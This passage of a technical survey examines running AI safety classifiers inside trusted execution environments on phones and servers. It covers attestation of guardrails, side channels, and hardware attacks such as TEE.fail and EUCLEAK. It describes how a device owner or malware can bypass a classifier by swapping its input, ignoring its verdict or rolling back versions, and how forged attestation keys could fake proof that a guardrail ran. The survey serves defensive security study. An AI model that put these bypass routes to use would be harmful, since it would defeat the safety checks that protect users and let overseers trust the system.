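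Some designs scramble the open part's weights and unscramble them inside the protected part. Wang and colleagues cite two problems with this. Many such schemes do not work with models whose weights have been compressed to a few bits, which phones rely on. Attackers can also recover much of what is hidden by starting from a similar public model. A later design, TEESlice, trains the model so that the open part holds nothing private, but this requires changing the model, and data still has to move back and forth between the two parts.

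Kiri and colleagues object that a conventional split also puts the software that runs the model inside the secure state, next to keys and update code. A flaw in that software could expose everything else there. Their alternative for microcontrollers runs the model in a third environment that the normal state cannot read and that cannot access the secure state's data. On their test board, this added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to each run, and the secure state needed over 95% less code than in earlier designs.

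Their system also lets the model's supplier limit how many items a customer may submit. Unlike hardware isolation alone, this limit directly addresses the equation-solving problem. But the design does not cover physical attacks, including side-channel measurements.

### Proving which classifier ran

Keeping a classifier secret does not show anyone that it ran. An app developer or a regulator may want evidence that a phone's owner has not replaced the classifier with one that allows everything. Attestation provides this evidence in several steps:

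1. When a program loads into the protected environment, the hardware computes its hash, called the measurement.
2. The person or service that wants proof, called the verifier, sends a fresh random number.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement and the random number.
4. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the hardware's maker, that the measurement matches the approved program, and that the random number is the one it sent.

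The random number stops a device from sending an old report after its owner has changed the software. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, stresses that a valid report shows only that the approved model ran in the approved environment, not whether the model judged well.

Kiri and colleagues explain that basic attestation shows which software is on a device but not what that software computes. For a safety classifier, it shows that the right classifier is installed. A stronger form, proof of execution, ties the attestation report to a particular run, including its input and output, so it shows that the classifier judged a particular item and reached a particular verdict. The hardware issues this proof only if the run finishes without interference. The proof also reveals the verdict to whoever receives it, unless the designer leaves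 the verdict out.

Phones already have some of the necessary parts. Samsung's Knox Vault stores a key for attesting a device's health. On the Pixel 10, Google uses the Titan M2 and other secure hardware to support Content Credentials, which are signed records of how a photo was made.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied attestation to a safety classifier in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, though in the cloud and not on a phone. They wanted users of an online agent to be able to verify that its developer applied the advertised safety check. They built an agent with the open-source software OpenClaw and put it into a protected environment on Amazon's servers, along with a public program that passes every request and answer through the check. The hardware measures the public program but not the agent, so the developer can keep the agent's instructions private.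 Each attestation report includes a hash of the user's request and the agent's answer.

The team then tampered with the checking code 10 times, a byte of the report 100 times and the agent's answer 100 times, and verification correctly failed every time.

Protection made the system 25% to 38% slower, depending on the task. One safety check took 547 milliseconds on average instead of 421. Producing a report added about 98 milliseconds, and verifying one took 5 milliseconds. The protected server also cost about 18 times as much per hour as the small server that would otherwise have been enough, mainly because the whole system has to fit in memory.

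The classifier itself was Llama Guard 3, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. On a public set of chat messages, it had a recall of 0.54 for unsafe content, which means that it caught 54% of the unsafe items. Its precision was 0.59, so 41% of the items it flagged were actually safe. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

A user could therefore hold a valid proof for an answer that the classifier had misjudged. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as evidence of safety. They also warn that a dishonest developer can study the public checking code and look for answers that get past it. The agent might also bypass the check if it can run commands inside the protected environment, so they suggest that the part the developer keeps private should contain only written instructions.

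Llama Guard ran on an outside company's servers, not inside the protected environment. The public program sent each item to those servers and received the verdict over the internet. The attestation report therefore proved that the program asked for a verdict and handled it correctly, but users had to trust the company to run the right model. On a phone, attestation could cover the classifier's computation only if the classifier ran inside the protected environment. There it would need memory and NPU access that most phones now reserve for ordinary apps.

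## What still leaks or fails when the classifier is isolated

Suppose a phone runs its safety classifier in a protected environment with enough memory and access to the NPU, and attestation confirms that the right code is there. Ordinary software still supplies the prompt, receives the verdict and decides what to do next. Stronger hardware would not change this, because the designer left those steps outside the protected environment.

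### The input and the verdict

An owner who controls the operating system can bypass the classifier by changing its input or ignoring its verdict. The owner's software can show the classifier a harmless sentence such as "today was rough", collect a "safe" verdict, and then give the generative model a different prompt. It can also submit the real prompt, receive an "unsafe" verdict, and start the generative model anyway. In both cases, the classifier works as its maker intended and its weights stay secret.

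An ordinary program on the same device cannot do this to another app, because an intact operating system delivers the real prompt and enforces the verdict. The gap matters when malware has taken over the kernel, or when the classifier is supposed to restrict whoever controls the device, such as an owner who has jailbroken a phone to remove its image blocking.

The caller may supply settings along with the prompt, such as the locale or the permissive mode of Apple's guardrails. If ordinary software chooses them, a hostile operating system can choose the most lenient ones, so the designer has to set them inside the isolation boundary.

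A signed verdict closes part of the gap. The protected environment holds a secret key K and attaches a signature to each verdict:

τ = Sign(K, H(u), v, r)

H(u) is the hash of the item u, v is the verdict, and r is a random number that the requester picks for each request. Changing any of the three makes the signature invalid, so the owner cannot turn "unsafe" into "safe" or reuse an earlier "safe". But software has to check the signature and compare H(u) with the hash of the text that the generative model is about to read. If that software runs outside the boundary, an owner with full control can delete the check. Signed verdicts work better when the party that needs them is not on the owner's device, for example a messaging service that accepts a picture only with a valid signed verdict.

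An owner might also reinstall an older version of the classifier, which still has a valid signature and whose mistakes may be well known. The usual defence is a counter that can only increase, stored where the operating system cannot lower it. Apple gives the Secure Enclave its own storage chip, on a dedicated connection, for this kind of protection.

### Binding the two models together

The reliable way to bind the models is to put the generative model behind the same boundary, so that no usable copy of it exists outside. A request would then run as follows:

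1. The protected environment copies the prompt into its own memory.
2. The classifier judges that copy.
3. If the verdict is "safe", the generative model reads the same copy and writes its answer inside the boundary.
4. The classifier judges the answer, and the environment releases it only if the verdict is "safe" again.

The prompt must be copied before the classifier checks it, the same order the Secure Enclave follows when it starts. Otherwise, the operating system could change the prompt after the classifier had approved it. The operating system can still alter a prompt before the copy, but then the model answers the altered prompt. It can also refuse to pass on requests, but it cannot get an unchecked answer out of the protected model.

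In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a server system with a similar property. It protects a router that forwards requests from programs such as coding agents to the companies that run language models. The operator of an ordinary router can read and rewrite everything that passes through it. In this design, only the 851 lines of code that carry the text run in a protected environment, while accounts and billing stay outside. The user's software checks the attestation before it sends any text. The operator can still make a request fail but cannot pass off an altered answer as genuine. The router adds about six milliseconds per request.

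That system relies on the user's software running on a different machine from the adversary. On a phone with a compromised kernel, the app, the keyboard and the display all depend on software that the adversary controls. Binding the models therefore stops an owner from misusing the protected model but does not hide a user's prompt from malware. Hiding the prompt would also require a protected path from the touchscreen to the model and from the model to the display.

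The main cost is memory. Apple's 3-billion-parameter model of 2025 takes up about 0.75 gigabytes, and with a 0.5-gigabyte classifier it would use about 10% of the memory in a phone with 12 gigabytes. An 8-billion-parameter model at four bits per parameter needs 4 gigabytes. The key-value cache has to be inside too, because it holds information about the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, each token adds

2 × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

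to that cache, or about 0.5 gigabytes for a conversation of 4,000 tokens. With the classifier, the total comes to 5 gigabytes, more than 40% of the phone's memory.

Speed is a smaller problem. On Wang and colleagues' TrustZone system, protected models generated text at most 4.9% more slowly than unprotected ones, which would add about half a second to a ten-second answer. Flexibility suffers more, because Apple's framework lets developers plug in any provider's model, and the phone's maker would have to admit each of those models to the protected environment or leave it unbound.

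Protecting only the generative model's decryption key adds much less overhead. The weights stay encrypted in storage, and the protected environment releases the key after a "safe" verdict. But a single harmless prompt then puts the decrypted weights in ordinary memory, where an owner with full control of the device can copy them and run them without a classifier from then on. Protecting the key helps only if the decrypted weights also stay inside the protected environment.

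A designer might instead protect only the generative model's last layer, together with the output check. For Llama-3-8B at four bits, that layer is about 0.26 gigabytes. Every token would first appear inside the boundary, where the classifier could check it. But the unprotected part of the model needs each token to compute the next one, so the text would leave the boundary token by token before the classifier had checked the whole answer. An owner who recorded the layer's inputs and outputs could probably also train a replacement for it.

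Pictures that arrive in messages are harder to control than generated text, because the picture is normally in ordinary memory before the classifier runs. A blur works only if the app applies it. To enforce the blur, the phone would have to keep the picture encrypted until the classifier returns a result and then decrypt it on a protected path to the screen, as many phones do for rented films.

Even complete binding covers only the model behind the boundary, so a device's owner can still install a different, openly published model and run it without a classifier. Binding makes sense for a company that wants to control how people use its own model, but it cannot guarantee that a device never produces unsafe text.

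### What an observer can still measure

Xie and colleagues define precisely what their protected environment hides, and a builder can use the same form of definition for a classifier. They list everything the operator can observe about a request, including its length, its timing and whether it succeeded. Call this list L. An adversary picks two requests with identical lists, the system processes one of them at random, and the adversary guesses which. The adversary's advantage over a coin toss is

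Adv = |Pr(correct guess) − 1/2|

and the system is secure if this is practically zero. For two requests with different lists, the definition promises nothing.

A blocked prompt and an allowed prompt rarely produce the same list, because the generative model runs only for the allowed one. The guarantee therefore does not cover the verdict, even if the whole prompt stays secret. Constant work and stand-in prompts make the lists more alike, and a classifier needs them as much inside a protected environment as outside it.

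How much an observer can measure depends on which hardware the classifier still shares:

| Source of information | TrustZone, CPU only | Protected mode using the NPU | Separate security chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from request to reply | Open | Open | Open |
| Shared CPU core and its private caches | Open | Open for steps on the CPU | Removed |
| Larger shared caches and memory bandwidth | Open | Open | Removed if the chip has its own memory |
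| NPU occupancy | Not involved | Open | Not involved |
| Power and electromagnetic emissions | Open | Open | Open, though makers harden the encryption units |

A protected mode blocks some attacks by a co-resident program. Flush+Reload on a model file stops working because the program can no longer share the memory that holds the weights. If the hardware clears its working memory at each switch, the program also cannot read data left there. Prime+Probe needs only a shared cache, so it may still work unless the chip divides or clears that cache. GATEBLEED likewise worked inside Intel's SGX because the matrix unit was shared, and PLATYPUS used a power meter that measured both protected and ordinary code.

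Isolation can even make a classifier easier to recognise. On an ordinary Neural Engine, an observer who notices a burst of activity has to guess which of many features caused it. The engine's secure mode makes ordinary jobs wait while the hardware resets. If few features use that mode, the pause would point to one of them. A builder would have to test whether an app can detect the pause.

Design changes can reintroduce shared hardware, as happened with the Secure Enclave. Its neural network computations once ran on dedicated hardware but now compete with other programs for the main Neural Engine. The enclave also shares memory chips with the rest of the device.

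Encrypting that memory hides its contents but not necessarily the pattern of reads. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues monitored the connection between a processor and its memory. The addresses sent over it were unencrypted, and the team used them to extract detailed access patterns of protected programs. They could not see reads served from the processor's caches, because those never reached the connection.

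A language model would be very vulnerable to this method. TinyLlama's embedding table has 32,000 rows, and an address that identifies the row also identifies the token, revealing up to 15 bits. The cache attack on Apple's M1 narrowed each token to one of 128 groups, or 7 bits. Caches would hide few lookups, since the model reads gigabytes of weights between lookups, which pushes earlier rows out of the cache.

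### Attacks on server memory in 2025

All the leaks described so far can occur even when the hardware works as its maker intended. In 2025, three attacks broke the protected environments of server processors. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module, so someone had to open the machine.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploited deterministic encryption, in which the same contents at the same address always produce the same encrypted block:

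c = E(K, a, m)

Here K is the key, a is the address and m is the contents. Suppose a classifier stores its verdict in a block that otherwise holds only zeros. Only two encrypted values can appear there, and if one appears 95% of the time, an observer can guess that it means "safe" without knowing K.

The WireTap team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, targeted servers with third-generation Intel Xeon processors and DDR4 memory. According to Intel (2025), the team built a dictionary matching encrypted values to their contents, which an attacker could use to recover secrets inside SGX, including the keys that sign attestation reports.

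The Battering RAM interposer manipulated the signals between the processor and memory instead of recording them. It made a protected address and an unprotected one point to the same memory location, which gave the attacker read and write access to memory protected by Intel's SGX. It also defeated SEV, AMD's equivalent. The interposer cost less than 50 euros, and KU Leuven, where much of the team works, warns that the attack leaves no trace. The same researchers had broken AMD's protection in 2024 with $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD fixed the earlier flaw in software, but the new interposer got around the fix.

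*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the WireTap approach to DDR5 memory and newer processors from Intel and AMD. The equipment, much of it second-hand, cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. The researchers also needed control of the server's operating system, which they used to steer the data they wanted into the one part of memory they could observe.

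The team then extracted the key that certifies attestation reports from an Intel server whose status was fully trusted and up to date. With that key they could sign a false report for any program on any computer. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from another machine as their own, and ran AI workloads without protection while verification still succeeded. On an AMD server they recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The library's code was constant-time, meaning its running time did not depend on the key, but this does not stop an attacker who can recognise the contents of memory.

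For a safety classifier, a leaked attestation key could be worse than a leaked prompt. An attacker with the key from one compromised machine could forge reports that classifiers ran on computers anywhere, even if they never ran. Users of a service like Proof-of-Guardrail could not detect the forgery if the leaked key was the one that signs their own platform's reports.

Intel told the TEE.fail team that it cannot change the memory encryption of current processors with an update. It does recommend an integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, against attacks that redirect memory as Battering RAM does. Integrity checks detect altered memory, so they should do little against someone who only reads it. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists both generations as affected.

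Chuang and colleagues attribute the weakness to a trade-off between encryption strength and memory size. Older SGX on personal computers used stronger memory encryption but covered at most 512 megabytes. Intel switched to deterministic encryption to protect up to 1 terabyte on servers. A classifier with half a gigabyte of weights would barely have fitted under the old limit, and most generative models would not have fitted.

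The server attacks do not transfer easily to phones. Server memory comes on modules in slots, but phone makers solder memory down, often directly on top of the main chip, so inserting an interposer would take very skilled work. But TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so an attacker who inserted one on a phone without separate encryption would not need a dictionary.

### Flaws in phones and security chips

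Apple cannot fix a flaw in the Secure Enclave's boot ROM, its built-in startup code, after the chip is made. iDownloadBlog's *Luca Todesco teases SEPROM code execution with checkra1n* (2020) credits the Pangu Team with presenting such a flaw at a security conference that year. The iPhone Wiki's *blackbird Exploit* describes the resulting exploit, which runs unapproved code on the enclave in devices with A8, A9, A10 and T2 chips. The flaw is in how the enclave reads a value that the main processor controls, so the attacker must also take over the main processor's startup, typically with the checkm8 exploit and physical access to the device.

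An exploit that ran code on the iPhone 7's Secure Enclave did not expose everything the enclave protected. Elcomsoft's *checkm8 Extraction* describes how the company, which sells forensic software, used the exploit but could unlock the phone's data only if the investigator already knew the passcode. Without the passcode, it got very little. A classifier on that enclave would have been less protected than the user's files, because its weights would have to be in readable form whenever it ran, and the attacker would not need a passcode to decrypt them.

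Apple has limited what this kind of flaw can do on chips from the A13 onwards. A separate component called the Boot Monitor computes the hash that ties some of the enclave's keys to its operating system, so a modified system should not be able to use them even if the startup code has a mistake. Software has helped older devices too. According to Elcomsoft's *iOS Forensic Toolkit 8.0 Now Official*, a change to the enclave in iOS 16 blocked the company's data extraction on nearly all phones with an A11 chip, although the main processor's flaw remained.

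In 2026, an exploit called usbliter8 revealed a flaw in the startup code of the main processor in Apple's A12 and A13 chips. Security Affairs' *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* reports that an attacker needs physical access and that Apple cannot patch the flaw in existing chips. The exploit does not break the Secure Enclave, but its discoverers, quoted by 9to5Mac, say it "opens up wider attack vectors" against the enclave.

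Someone using usbliter8 can start a modified operating system that ignores the safety classifier's verdict, without breaking the enclave. This has little practical effect on Apple's own generative models, because phones with the affected chips are too old to run them. A third-party app could still run a small model on those phones.

EUCLEAK, from 2024, broke a different kind of security chip by measuring it. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, attacked chips from Infineon that protect keys in passports, payment devices and YubiKeys, which are small tokens for signing in to accounts. Such a chip signs messages with a method called ECDSA. For each signature it picks a fresh secret number k and computes

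s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

where h is the hash of the message, d is the permanent secret key, and r, s and n are public. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula and calculate d:

d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n

In Infineon's software, the time to compute k⁻¹ depended on the secret number, and a probe near the chip picked up the difference. Roche needed a few minutes of measurements and about a day of calculation to recover a YubiKey's key, enough to make a working copy. The attacker has to open the token's plastic case and use expensive equipment. The flaw went undetected for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. Samsung and Google cite evaluations under the same scheme for their phone chips. Those evaluations are useful evidence, but they can miss a side channel.

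Infineon had a working patch within about three months of Roche's report, but many tokens will never receive a fix because Yubico does not allow firmware updates on its keys. Newer tokens use Yubico's own encryption software. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rates the problem as moderate because an attacker needs the token and often a PIN or password. The advisory also warns that someone with a stolen attestation key could make a fake YubiKey that passes as genuine. A phone whose security chip signed proofs about its classifier would face the same risk. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group reproduced the attack.

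Software can sometimes attack a separate chip without physical access. TPM-Fail (2020), which Roche counts among the most important recent breaks, recovered signing keys by timing how long a security chip took to reply. The chip's separate processor and memory did not prevent this.

### What the makers promise

Intel and AMD responded to the memory attacks by citing limits they had already published. Intel stated in 2021 that its server encryption provides limited confidentiality and does not protect integrity against someone with physical access. Intel does not plan to file the attacks in the public register of vulnerabilities. AMD announced no fixes in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV's current version.

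That is a reasonable position for a server in a locked, guarded building. Chuang and colleagues object that many customers use these environments so that they do not have to trust the operator, who can enter the building. Some services now require evidence of where a server is, or accept only particular processors. Intel likewise suggests that owners identify which machines they control.

On a phone, how much it matters that physical attacks are excluded depends on whom the classifier serves. If it protects the owner's messages from a hostile app, the exclusion matters little, because the owner usually keeps hold of the phone. It matters more if the classifier restricts the owner, because the person the maker needs to stop then has unlimited time with the device.

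TEE.fail fell outside Intel's and AMD's stated guarantees. Makers of security chips, however, advertise resistance to probes and power analysis, so EUCLEAK broke a protection that customers had reason to expect.

Isolation is useful against an app installed from a store, since the memory attacks, the startup attacks and EUCLEAK don't help such an app. Even if it breaks into the kernel, it cannot read the classifier's weights directly. An app without kernel access also loses some of the most precise cache methods and has to rely on noisier signals.

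The table below assumes that the hardware has no known flaw and that the builder has not added constant work or stand-in prompts. In its last column, the generative model runs on ordinary hardware.

| Observer | Classifier alone in a protected mode | Both models in a protected mode | Small classifier on a security chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-resident program | Protects the weights and score from direct reading, even after a kernel flaw. Occupancy can reveal the verdict. | Extends this to the generative model. A missing answer still reveals a block. | Also removes the shared core. A missing answer still reveals a block. |
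| Owner or malware in control of the operating system | Protects the weights and threshold, but not the prompt. Software can ignore the verdict. | Also makes the generative model read only what the classifier approved. The prompt is readable on its way in. | Protects the weights and threshold, but not the prompt. Software can ignore the verdict. |
| Person nearby with a probe | No dependable protection. Distance and noise are the main obstacles. | No dependable protection. | Protects keys better than it protects the classifier's arithmetic. |
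| Someone who can open the device | Hides memory contents only if the hardware encrypts them, and may still expose access patterns. | The same, for both models. | Best protection for keys and stored weights, but the generative model stays exposed. |
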